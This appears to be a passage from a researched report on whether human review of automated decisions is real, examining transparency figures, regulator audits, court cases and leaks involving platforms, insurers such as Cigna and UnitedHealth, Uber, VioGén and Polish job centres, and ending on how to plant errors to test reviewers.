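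People who appeal probably have better cases than those who don't, so the true share is likely to be below 80%, but readers can't tell from the published figures how far below. If an insurer publishes the overturn rate without the number of appeals, readers can't calculate even the lower limit.

Some of those 8,000 denials may also have been reasonable given what was in the file at the time, if the patient's doctor sent a missing test result only with the appeal. A more useful figure would count only the denials that an insurer reversed without receiving new information. A high number would mean that reviewers were misreading files or not reading them, but it wouldn't show which.

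A low overturn rate on appeal is weak evidence that the first review was real, because the person who hears the appeal may see the same software recommendation as the first reviewer and follow it for the same reason. A blind check of a random sample of denials would provide much better evidence.

### The missing figures

The two most prominent reporting schemes, the European templates and the American metrics, include neither an override rate nor the time a reviewer spends on a case. Some smaller jurisdiction may require one of these figures. A platform can comply fully with the DSA, and an insurer with the CMS rule, without publishing anything about how carefully people review individual cases.

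Organisations would probably object first to the cost. The eight social media platforms sent the EU database an average of 3.4 million records a day in late 2025, so adding one more field would be a small change for them. Their systems presumably already record when a moderator opens an item and when they make a decision. A small insurer with older software would have more to build. Lawmakers could exempt such firms, as the DSA reserves its heaviest duties for platforms with more than 45 million users.

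Trade secrecy is a less convincing objection. The DSA already makes the largest platforms publish the precision and recall of their software, which reveal more about its quality than the override rate an insurer might want to keep from competitors. A median review time reveals nothing about how a model works. Figures broken down by type of case might help people cheat the system by showing where reviewers are most hurried, but a regulator could receive those in confidence.

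The objection that such figures would mislead people is harder to answer. YouTube's recall and X's count of English speakers show how easily a required number can be wrong, even with an official template. Platforms also complain that the rules are unclear. Google has criticised the lack of precise guidance on counting users, and its complaint seems justified, since it reported 47 million signed-in users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people.

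But unreliable figures can still be useful if a law requires two of them about the same decisions. Researchers found the problems in X's records by comparing dates with claims about automation, and then comparing both with the report. If an insurer had to publish review times, staff numbers and case volumes, outsiders could compare those figures in the same way.

### The EU's rules for platform workers

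About 43 million people in the EU work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. If an app suspends a driver's account, the driver may lose a week's income before anyone answers a complaint. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, requires a person to decide whether to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account or end the contract. Workers can also ask for an explanation and a human review of automated decisions that affect their rights. The platform has two weeks to respond, according to Financiarul's *Termenul de preluare în lege a regulilor UE pentru curierii și șoferii*.

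The two weeks are again a waiting time. The rule that a person must decide suspensions has the same weakness as Canada's rule for high-impact systems, because a manager could confirm a hundred suspensions from a list in one morning.

The directive does give workers' representatives a chance to ask about this. Platforms must inform and consult them before introducing or substantially changing automated systems that monitor or evaluate workers, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026). The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) also lists human oversight and reporting to authorities among the duties. These reports go to officials, so the public may never see them. A union might make better use of staffing figures than the public could, because its members know when the app suspended them, what reason they were given and whether the reply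 to their complaint mentioned anything they had written. If a platform told a union that two people decide all suspensions in a country, the union could count its members' suspensions and work out whether two people could have read the cases.

Most workers cannot yet rely on any of this, because the directive takes effect through national laws and most governments missed the deadline of 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to a count by the news site EUobserver, reported in 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden already met parts of the directive. A few days earlier, Human Rights Watch had counted only three countries as compliant, leaving out Lithuania, and found that eight,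 including Germany, had not published a draft.

Some countries may go further than the directive requires. Poland published a draft in August 2026 that would require detailed reporting from platforms, according to The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026). Others may do less. Employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the directive, and unions warn that some governments plan to weaken their existing labour laws, as Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. ETUC (2026), the European trade union confederation, insists in a manual for the national negotiations that the core of the directive can no longer be renegotiated. The Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delays with the directive on whistle-blowers.

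## Inspections and outside audits of systems in use

A union that doubts a platform's staffing figures can check them against a count of its members' suspensions. An inspector with access to the platform's records could examine a single suspension, which published figures don't allow. The inspector could look up which manager confirmed it and how long the driver's file was open, then ask the manager what the file contained. But inspectors' access varies widely, and several of the best-known investigations had much less access than the word "audit" suggests.

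### What an inspector can look at

An inspector with access to the logs can work out review times for refusals alone, or for a single reviewer, instead of relying on an average the organisation chose to publish. The inspector can also look at the reviewer's screen to see whether the evidence appears next to the score or several clicks away, and whether there is a working button for rejecting the output. Training slides and managers' instructions show what staff have learned to do when they disagree with the software.

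Interviews can help explain an override rate. Reviewers who almost never overrule the software may say that it is nearly always right, that they have no time to check, or that a colleague who overruled it got into trouble.

Reviewers probably take more care when an inspector is watching, and they may not speak freely if their manager picked them for the interview. Logs from the months before the visit are harder to make look better for the inspection.

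### The ICO's audit toolkit

In Britain, the ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, describes what the regulator expects organisations to have in place. It is written for technical specialists and compliance staff. The table lists the main expectations, with examples of how an inspector might test each one.

| What the ICO expects | What an inspector might check |
|---|---|
| Reviewers are independent and can influence senior decisions, and job descriptions reflect this | Whether the reviewers' own manager also has to meet targets for cases closed |
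| Reviewers have a manageable caseload and enough time | Cases per reviewer per day, compared with the times in the log |
| Reviewers have suitable qualifications and training | Whether a reviewer can explain what a particular score means |
| The organisation logs each override, with reasons | Whether the reasons refer to facts in the file, and whether the change took effect |
| The organisation has a test plan with a sampling method, a sample size and target accuracy rates | Whether anyone has run the tests, and what error rate they found |
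| Senior managers receive the test results | What the managers did after a bad result |

An organisation whose human review is only nominal could still meet several of these expectations by employing well-qualified people, giving them a full training course and keeping an override log, even if the log was nearly empty. An error rate from the test plan would help an inspector interpret that log.

The ICO also expects organisations to log what reviewers considered in making their final decisions. An inspector could read a hundred of these entries from cases where the reviewer agreed with the software. If they all used the same sentence, the inspector would have reason to check how long each file was open, though similar cases may deserve similar entries.

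Organisations should also be able to recheck a reviewer's decisions if that reviewer turns out to be unreliable, which requires the log to identify who made each decision. If an outside company does the reviewing, the organisation should check that the company reviews decisions at the right stage and as instructed.

Mystery shopping is the only item that directly tests judgement. Someone deliberately supplies misleading information, apparently to see whether the reviewer will disagree with the software. The ICO expects the override log and the job descriptions, but lists mystery shopping only as an option to consider. An organisation could therefore meet the toolkit's expectations without finding out whether its reviewers notice mistakes.

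### British recruiters who thought they had human review

The ICO has also examined whether employers had the human involvement they claimed. It gathered evidence from over 30 of them between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired* (2026), which it published on 31 March 2026 (Carter, 2026). The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO says its findings did not come from an audit or investigation.

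Most of the employers believed their software only supported decisions. They told the ICO that hiring managers had to review candidates' scores, usually on a dashboard, and choose by hand who went on to the next stage. But employers could not consistently show the ICO how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. It concluded that many employers were probably making solely automated decisions.

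In the ICO's example of this problem, a hiring tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The hiring manager can see every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. In practice, the manager concentrates on the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections rubber-stamped and counts them as solely automated. Because the manager has the information and authority to review the red candidates properly, an inspector who checked only the screen and the training course would have found nothing wrong.

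The inspector, rather than the employer, should choose which cases to examine. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the tool marks 100 green, 200 amber and 700 red. The manager reads all the green applications and half the amber ones, or 200 in total. If the employer picks ten applications to show the inspector, the manager may have read all ten. If the inspector draws ten at random, the chance that the manager has read them all is about one in ten million, and on average eight will be unread.

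The ICO accepts that hiring managers and psychologists often help to design the scoring, but says this is not enough human involvement, because they do it long before anyone applies and cannot change the result for a particular candidate.

The ICO inferred that review was missing and did not publish a measurement of it. In its findings on human involvement, it described the employers as a group and did not report how many had failed to review candidates or how long managers spent on each one. Its use of "likely" and "unlikely" reflects this. The sample may also be unrepresentative, though the direction of any bias is unclear. An employer that knew its managers were rubber-stamping rejections would have had less reason to volunteer, so the problem may be more common outside the sample. But a small firm with twenty applicants has less need to rely on scores, so the problem may be less common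 among such firms.

Other evidence suggests that automatic rejection is common. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-check company, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff said they had automated rejections entirely. The ICO's own study is more relevant to whether claims of human review are true, because most of the employers in it made such claims and these respondents did not.

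In the same report, the ICO told employers across the economy to check their own recruitment and, if managers rely on scores alone, to make the human review real or apply the legal safeguards. It also expects software developers to reconsider how they design and market their tools. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) notes that the regulator had promised in 2025 to hold employers to account if they failed to respect people's rights. But the ICO presented the report as a call to action, and a rejected applicant cannot learn from the findings whether a manager read their application.

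### Poland's job centres

Polish job centres used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, by the researcher Jedrzej Niklas, describes the system. The software scored each person on 24 pieces of data. Eight, including age, gender and disability, came from registration, and the rest came from an interview at a computer. About two-thirds of people were in the second profile, which received the most resources. About 30% were in the third, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic disease or addiction, and job centres offered them little in practice. A clerk who wrongly left someone in the third profile could therefore deprive that person of most of the help available.

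The labour ministry intended the profile as advice, and the system let clerks accept or refuse it. According to early statistics, they overrode it in just under 1 in 100 cases. The article does not identify who compiled these statistics.

The rate alone is ambiguous because AlgorithmWatch gives no error rate for the software, and the right profile is hard to determine for someone whose prospects depended partly on the help they got.

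Most clerks lacked the time to consider the computer's decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if they overrode one and someone later questioned the change. As a result, the computer in effect made the final decision in many job centres, while in others its result was one part of a wider assessment. This is good evidence that review was nominal in some offices, but it does not show how many.

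Clerks could also influence the profile without overriding it. When they asked someone about the main obstacle to returning to work, they had to match the answer to one of 22 preset options. The ministry advised them to hide the questionnaire and the options from the interviewee, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, an academic study of the system. A clerk who wanted a different profile could have chosen a different option, and the statistics would have shown no override. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks sometimes adjusted decisions to suit what the unemployed person expected, but does not say how. Some of the 99% of profiles that clerks accepted may therefore have reflected the clerks' own judgement.

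Three institutions challenged the system, but none did so mainly by testing the clerks' review. The digital rights group Fundacja Panoptykon produced a report using statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. It also obtained the interview questions and scoring rules under freedom of information law and published them. One of its disputes with the ministry went to court. The rules helped people understand their profiles and helped some game the results.

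Poland's Supreme Audit Office, which oversees public spending, examined the profiling as part of a general review of job centres. It found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. The scoring treated women differently from men, and single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to end up in the third profile. These findings suggest that clerks were not correcting the pattern, but the auditors would have needed to examine individual decisions to learn whether clerks had considered doing so.

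The country's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Tribunal, mainly on the formal ground that parliament, not the government, should have specified the data used. The Tribunal agreed in 2018, and the government decided to abolish profiling by December 2019. Criticism of the system's effects had helped build the pressure, including from job centres, 44% of which told a government evaluation that profiling was useless in their daily work. But the legal defect was unrelated to how clerks reviewed profiles, and parliament could have fixed it by listing the data in a statute, without any change to that review.

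### VioGén and the 95% figure

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has attacked his partner or former partner will attack her again. It covers all of Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. In the version used from 2019, an officer marked 35 risk factors as present or absent, and the software used the answers to assign one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". The level determined the woman's protection. At the lowest levels, officers might check on her occasionally, while at the highest they might guard her home.

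*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, is often cited for the claim that officers kept the automatic level in 95% of cases. Eticas took this figure from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. The police introduced a new version of the form in 2019, and officers may have responded to it differently.

Eticas also writes in one passage that 95% of officers left the score unchanged. That is different from officers keeping 95% of scores, which could be true even if every officer changed a few.

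The figure is especially hard to interpret because officers could raise the level but not lower it. An officer who thought a level was too high had to leave it alone, and the case would have counted towards the 95% left unchanged. The 5% of changes could correct only errors that left a woman with too little protection. These are the most dangerous errors, so the restriction made some sense, but it gave officers less authority than the word "override" suggests.

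Eticas concluded that officers saw the level as more than a recommendation and were delegating their decisions to the system. This inference is plausible, but officers had to consider the woman's situation to fill in the form, and they may have agreed with the result because it followed from their answers. They therefore knew more about each case than the British managers who rejected red candidates at a glance. The 95% figure does not show whether officers thought again after the software produced a level.

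Research that Eticas cites offers better evidence that officers relied too much on the software. It suggests that they became more likely to accept its results when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload. Unless the software became more accurate during those months, some of the extra agreement must have come from lack of time. Eticas had no data on how this affected women's protection.

To gather its own evidence, Eticas worked for seven months with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of domestic violence. It interviewed 31 women whom VioGén had assessed, surveyed seven lawyers, and spoke to two representatives of the foundation. It also analysed public records on 126 women who had reported violence and were later killed by their partners or former partners. No police officers took part, and Eticas had no access to VioGén's data.

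Over 80% of the women described problems with the questionnaire. Many had answered it in shock, straight after an attack, and 35% never learned their risk level. One said that officers in one city refused her complaint and told her to go back to her country. When she reported the same man in another city, VioGén rated her risk as high. The women came from a support network and the sample was small, as Eticas acknowledges, so these percentages may not hold for everyone. They still point to a weakness that an override rate would not show, because an officer who enters poor answers has little basis for correcting the result.

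AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) reports, from a document that El Mundo published in 2014, that 14 of the 15 women killed that year after reporting their attacker had a low or unspecified risk level. According to figures that Eticas reproduces, about 94% of all active cases in 2015 were at the two lowest levels, so the women who died had received much the same levels as everyone else. Neither the software nor the officers, who could raise a level, had singled them out. However, 15 cases are too few to show much, and VioGén was at that time built to predict new assaults, not killings.

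### How the Spanish authorities responded

Eticas had tried to get inside access first. It approached Spain's interior ministry in 2018 and needed a member of parliament's help to get a meeting. It later offered a free and confidential internal audit, which the ministry welcomed but never took up.

The ministry does not appear to have replied publicly to the 2022 audit. In 2020, Juan José López Ossorio, the psychologist in charge of VioGén, told AlgorithmWatch in writing that the system used a "simple algorithm", but he declined to disclose the formula. In 2024 the New York Times reported that the government had refused to open the algorithm to outside auditors and had not released comprehensive data on its effectiveness. The Star reprinted the article as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

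Researchers at the University of Valencia had more direct contact with the people who use VioGén. For *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (2025), which Martínez Garay coordinated, they interviewed police officers, judges, lawyers and forensic doctors, and used some material from the authorities. They left out anything covered by a confidentiality agreement. An outsider may therefore have to choose between seeing the records and being free to publish their contents.

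The police began using a new version, VioGén-2, in October 2024, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory. The interior ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which sets the rules for it, took effect on 30 June 2025. Under these rules, the officer makes the final decision, whether or not it agrees with the system's assessment, and can modify the result when they have information that justifies it. The general definitions refer to changing the result, not just raising it, but officers must also follow the protocol's detailed rules.

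The ministry also abolished the "unappreciated" level. It acknowledged that some women in that category were later attacked, some of them seriously. There are now four levels, starting at "low".

These changes give officers clearer formal authority, but they don't show how officers use it. It would help if the ministry published a new override rate, especially if it separated increases from decreases and included the number of new assaults at each level. It could do this without revealing the formula.

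### New York's bias audits

New York City requires outside audits of some hiring software, but employers can avoid them by relying on human judgement. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce on 5 July 2023, allows employers to use an automated employment decision tool only if it has had a bias audit and candidates have been notified, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. The audit compares how candidates of different sexes and races fare, but does not check whether a manager reads the applications.

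The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion, as the department explained in slides for its *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023). In *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes*, the law firm Fisher Phillips interprets this to mean that the tool must play the predominant role in a decision. The firm says an employer that makes sure human managers play that role can properly state that the law does not apply to it.

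Suppose a retailer's software ranks 3,000 applicants, and managers interview only people from the top 200. The retailer commissions no audit because, it says, its managers choose whom to hire. The other 2,800 applicants are in effect rejected automatically, much like the ICO's red candidates. An inspector could test the retailer's claim by checking how many of the lower-ranked applications anyone had opened. The public would see only that the retailer had published no audit, which would also be true of an employer that uses no software or one that ignores the law.

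In New York, an employer that overstates its managers' role also avoids the bias audit. The audit would have included figures on who the software selects, and these might have prompted someone to ask how closely managers were checking the software's choices.

Published audits have been scarce and hard to find. Gerchick and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit under Local Law 144 that they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 in total, and reported extensive difficulty locating and archiving them. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of employers' compliance, calls the law the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. It uses the term "disparate impact audit" instead, because the audits measure only one kind of bias, by race and gender.

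New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli audited the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In his December 2025 report, he called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

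The auditors also reviewed 32 companies themselves. They found 17 possible violations that the department had missed, while the department had found only one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) by RiskTemplate, which sells compliance templates. The auditors measured how well the department enforced the law by rechecking a sample of its work. The possible violations were failures to publish audits or notify candidates, so even if all 17 were real, they would not show that managers had failed to read applications.

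DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city promised to improve enforcement. Better enforcement would help with employers that admit using a covered tool and break the rules. But to catch employers that wrongly claim an exemption, the department would have to look at how their managers make decisions. According to Fisher Phillips, state lawmakers have proposed bills that would remove the exemption for employers whose managers play the main role in decisions and would let applicants sue both employers and software suppliers.

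The Comptroller has also criticised how the city oversees its own AI. In 2026 his office found that the city relied on its agencies to report which tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A spokesperson for the city's technology office replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That list could still be incomplete, and inspectors cannot examine human review in an unreported system. Comparing each agency's list with its software contracts would be a simple way to find some of the missing tools.

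## What courts, information requests and leaks have forced into the open

Eticas never got internal access to Spain's VioGén system, and the British employers who described their hiring to the ICO did so voluntarily. Lawsuits, information requests and leaks to journalists have made some records about human review public without the consent of the organisations involved.

### Uber's risk team

Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts, alleging fraud. Nobody from the company spoke to them or heard their side, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the later court ruling. With help from the App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU), a British union, the drivers used the GDPR's right of access to ask how Uber's software had contributed to the decisions. Drivers made similar requests to Ola, a rival company.

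The Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that the right to an explanation is limited to solely automated decisions, as Metikoš explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), a legal note on the rulings. The Uber drivers could therefore get an explanation only if nobody at the company had really reviewed their cases.

Uber claimed that its risk team in Kraków investigated each case by hand after receiving a signal of possible fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes two team members following internal protocols. The lower court accepted Uber's argument about human involvement, but the Court of Appeal overturned that decision on 4 April 2023, according to Fountain Court Chambers (2023). It found that Uber had not shown that the reviews were much more than "a purely symbolic act".

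The court had no examples or figures to show that the team contacted drivers after a temporary block and used the conversations to decide whether to make the block permanent. A driver might have had an innocent explanation that wasn't in Uber's data, such as a closed road that forced a detour. Uber could also have reported how many flagged drivers the team had cleared. If the team had cleared a third of them, that would have been good evidence that it used its authority.

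The ruling leaves open whether the team studied each file carefully, because Uber did not prove that it did. The finding concerns Uber's deactivations, whereas the linked Ola case, according to WageIndicator, was about matters such as a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile".

The court ordered the companies to disclose the main factors behind the automated decisions and their relative weight, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. It rejected trade secrecy as grounds for withholding everything. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber still had not complied for two drivers and owed €584,000 in penalties, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*. The lower court found Uber's explanation to a third driver sufficient, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers*.

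No register or published report would have exposed the problem at the time. Europe has no register of private companies' AI systems, and the EU had not yet adopted the Platform Work Directive.

Metikoš criticises the court's narrow reading of the right to an explanation, which exempts a company from that right if it persuades a court that its review is real. The explanation might have helped the driver to test that claim. In 2020 Austria's data protection authority granted a request for information even though the decision was not solely automated. Metikoš prefers that approach, which would let people see how the software contributed before they argue about what the reviewer did.

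In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over driver deactivations between 2018 and 2022. According to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, software suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or permanently removed those with low ratings, without any human intervention. Uber replied that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that fraud suspensions were usually brief, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions*. Uber has appealed, as PPC Land reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

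The fine concerns decisions that, in the authority's view, nobody reviewed. It doesn't confirm the 2023 finding about the Kraków team, because software could have immediately suspended a driver for suspected fraud and a person could have looked at the case later.

### What British immigration officials had to explain

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what officials should do next in a migrant's case. In an explanation quoted by the Information Commissioner's Office, the Home Office promised that a member of staff considers each recommendation and can accept or reject it. The ministry added that staff have no targets for doing either and that IPIC "is not an automated decision-making tool".

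The campaign group Privacy International obtained internal papers about the tool and published them with a complaint to the ICO in August 2025. They include a redacted data protection assessment, manuals for managers and caseworkers, and a training guide, according to Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025). PPC Land's *UK Home Office faces complaint over secretive immigration algorithms* reports that the training materials require caseworkers to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. Privacy International says officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

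A caseworker with a long queue can therefore save time by agreeing with the recommendation. Green had warned about agencies that require a justification for every override, and the IPIC papers show the Home Office doing something similar. The Home Office may want written reasons for rejections so that it can correct bad recommendations, but requiring them still gives caseworkers an incentive to agree.

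The rule also makes acceptances hard to check later. If an official accepts a recommendation without writing anything, the file may look the same whether the official spent half an hour reviewing it or no time at all. In a statement that Privacy International published, lawyers for migrants reported that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons. They also said that the Home Office uses the algorithm in decisions about people in immigration detention.

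Neither the rule nor the lawyers' experience shows how often officials approve recommendations without considering them. Finding that out would require rejection rates, review times and an independent measure of IPIC's errors.

The disclosures show that another tool in the complaint, which the Home Office uses in reviews of electronic monitoring such as GPS tags, processed 1,768 quarterly reviews between May and August 2023, or about 21 per working day. One official working six hours a day could have spent about 17 minutes on each, so the volume alone is no reason to suspect that officials skipped them.

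A record under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) would probably not have revealed IPIC's unequal rule. The Home Office could have truthfully written that trained staff accept or reject every recommendation. The rule was in the manuals, which departments don't have to attach.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Insurance laws in many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so such a rejection carries an implied promise that a doctor has considered the claim. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reviewed internal records from Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers. ProPublica, which also interviewed former Cigna officials, reported that the company's system let its doctors reject claims without opening the patient's file. Over two months the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending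 an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials took about 100 hours in total, so few of them can have received a long review. If doctors had spent two minutes on some claims and no time on the rest, 100 hours would have been enough for 3,000 claims, or 1%. More generally, if the average review time is m seconds, the share of cases that received at least t seconds cannot be more than m/t.

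The number of denials in the records supports the same conclusion without relying on the recorded times. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month, according to Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims*. A doctor who spent 160 hours that month on nothing but those claims would have had 9.6 seconds for each.

Two members of Cigna's health plans in California have sued the company, accusing it of breaking state rules that require a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable". The company said it uses technology to check the coding of standard, low-cost procedures and to pay doctors faster, according to The Hospitalist.

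Cigna may be describing the task fairly. If a rejection depends only on whether a procedure code matches a diagnosis, software could decide it correctly, and a doctor who opened the file might rarely change the result. The records do not show how many denials were wrong. But a doctor who approves denials in about a second is not checking for exceptions, so Cigna's reply supports automating these decisions openly more than it supports presenting them as medical review.

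The federal figures on prior authorisation would not have exposed this, even if insurers had been publishing them by then. They cover requests for approval before treatment, whereas the Cigna records concern requests for payment. The federal figures also give only the waiting time for a decision, which doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing the request.

### UnitedHealth's promise becomes a contract claim

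In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, a proposed class action filed in Minnesota in 2023, patients allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to deny them post-acute care, which is care after a hospital stay, often in a nursing facility. UnitedHealth's coverage documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim held that federal law overrode several of the patients' state-law claims against UnitedHealth. He let their contract claims continue because these depend on whether the company kept its own written promise, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). He later confirmed that the claims cover only breaches of the coverage documents, so a similar promise in a press release would probably not have supported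 them.

The documents do not require a physician's decision to be "meaningful", so UnitedHealth could still argue that physicians made the decisions even if the evidence shows that they signed denials without reading the files. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict is used to make coverage decisions at all, calling that a "faulty premise".

UnitedHealth wanted discovery, the stage at which the parties must hand over evidence, to begin with the named patients only. Discovery on other patients' cases would have followed only if the named patients' claims survived. The court refused in September 2025, as Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. A handful of cases might not show how human review usually worked, because the doctors in them could all have been unusually careful or unusually careless.

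By early 2026 UnitedHealth had produced some documents about policies and the medical directors who handle nursing facility claims. It had also identified the medical directors who reviewed the named patients' cases, and nine people involved in training. The patients asked for much more, and on 9 March Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins granted part of their request.

| Subject | What UnitedHealth must hand over | What it may keep |
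|---|---|---|
| Rules for reviewers | Policies and training on nursing facility claims since January 2017 | Policies for types of facility where it does not use nH Predict |
| The software | Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals and whether it was meant to supplant physicians' decisions | Source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
| Money | Projected savings on post-acute claims and documents on buying naviHealth to handle them | Figures on its overall value, revenue and profits |
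| Pressure on staff | Documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute recommendations | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict and the names of its members | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Individual decisions | Names and contact details of staff involved in ending coverage for 300 members of the proposed class | The names of everyone involved, whom it numbers in the thousands |

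Staff evaluations and pay rules could show whether employees risked being penalised for departing from the software's prediction. Policies from before and after July 2019, when UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict, could show whether doctors' role shrank. The order does not specifically mention override rates or review times, but UnitedHealth must produce all documents analysing or discussing nH Predict, and these may contain such figures.

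The court also cited a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. An insurer's published denial rates could reveal a similar rise. But doctors who conscientiously applied stricter rules could also have caused UnitedHealth's increase, so the patients still need the internal records.

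UnitedHealth originally had 21 days to comply. In May 2026 it asked for more time, and the patients did not oppose the request. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota granted it in its *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026). The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until 14 September to disclose expert evidence in support of a class action. In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026). Parties usually keep discovery documents to themselves until they file them in court, so the public may have to wait much longer to learn what the documents contain.

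### Who has to prove what

Readers can't conclude much from a vague register entry, because nobody has to prove it true. The American agencies that left questions about operator training blank may still have trained their operators. A court, however, can hold missing evidence against the party that bears the burden of proof.

The GDPR makes organisations responsible for showing that they comply with its principles. In a case in Amsterdam, Uber argued that it did not owe drivers an explanation because humans had reviewed its decisions. It could not support that claim, so the court treated the decisions as solely automated. The drivers did not have to find out what had happened in Kraków, which would have been very difficult for them.

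In an American contract case, the patients must generally prove the breach, but discovery makes this easier. A party requesting documents must first show that they are relevant, and a company that objects must then show that they are irrelevant or too burdensome to produce. UnitedHealth lost several of its objections under this rule, but it won on two types of facility after submitting a sworn statement that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict there. The court accepted the statement because the patients had no evidence to contradict it.

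These rules give companies different incentives for keeping records. An organisation that wants to rely on human review under the GDPR needs case notes and figures to prove it. A company concerned about American contract claims may prefer reviewers to write down as little as possible, although it must preserve relevant records once it expects a lawsuit.

Information laws do not require an agency to prove that its review is real. They generally give access only to existing records, so if IPIC caseworkers wrote no reasons for accepting recommendations, a request for those reasons would produce nothing. When files are leaked, the leaker chooses what journalists see. The Cigna figures would be more reliable if an independent expert had examined the full logs and established what the system counted as time spent on a case.

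All these routes are slow. The complaint behind the 2026 fine reached the French regulator in 2020, and the fine concerns conduct that ended in 2022. People also tend to sue, complain or leak when something already looks wrong, so four such cases cannot show how common nominal review is. The Minnesota order could partly solve this sampling problem for one insurer. If the parties choose the 300 class members at random and can establish whether anyone properly reviewed each case, they could estimate the share of real reviews across the class to within about six percentage points.

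## Tests of whether reviewers catch errors

Seeded cases contain planted errors, so they directly test whether a reviewer notices mistakes. They measure the catch rate, which can't be determined from the override rate alone. Court records can show that a doctor opened a patient's file, but not whether the doctor would have noticed a mistake in it.

### How to plant an error

Suppose a city's housing office uses software to assess applications for help with rent, and officers check every refusal before the letter goes out. The office's auditors want to know how many wrong refusals the officers stop. They first find out what mistakes the software makes, using successful appeals and a blind recheck of a random sample of refusals. If half of those mistakes come from out-of-date income data, about half of the errors the auditors plant in test cases should too. A test full of glaring errors, such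 as a file with somebody else's payslips in it, would overstate how many wrong refusals the officers stop.

The auditors then have to build files that look real. An invented applicant is the safest choice, because nobody can lose money over her, but an officer who looks her up in the tax records will find nothing and may guess that she is a test. Documents from a closed case are more convincing, but the auditors must disguise whose they are. Either way, the office's computer system must stop the officer's decision before it triggers a letter or a payment, and the auditors must remove the file from the office's statistics afterwards.

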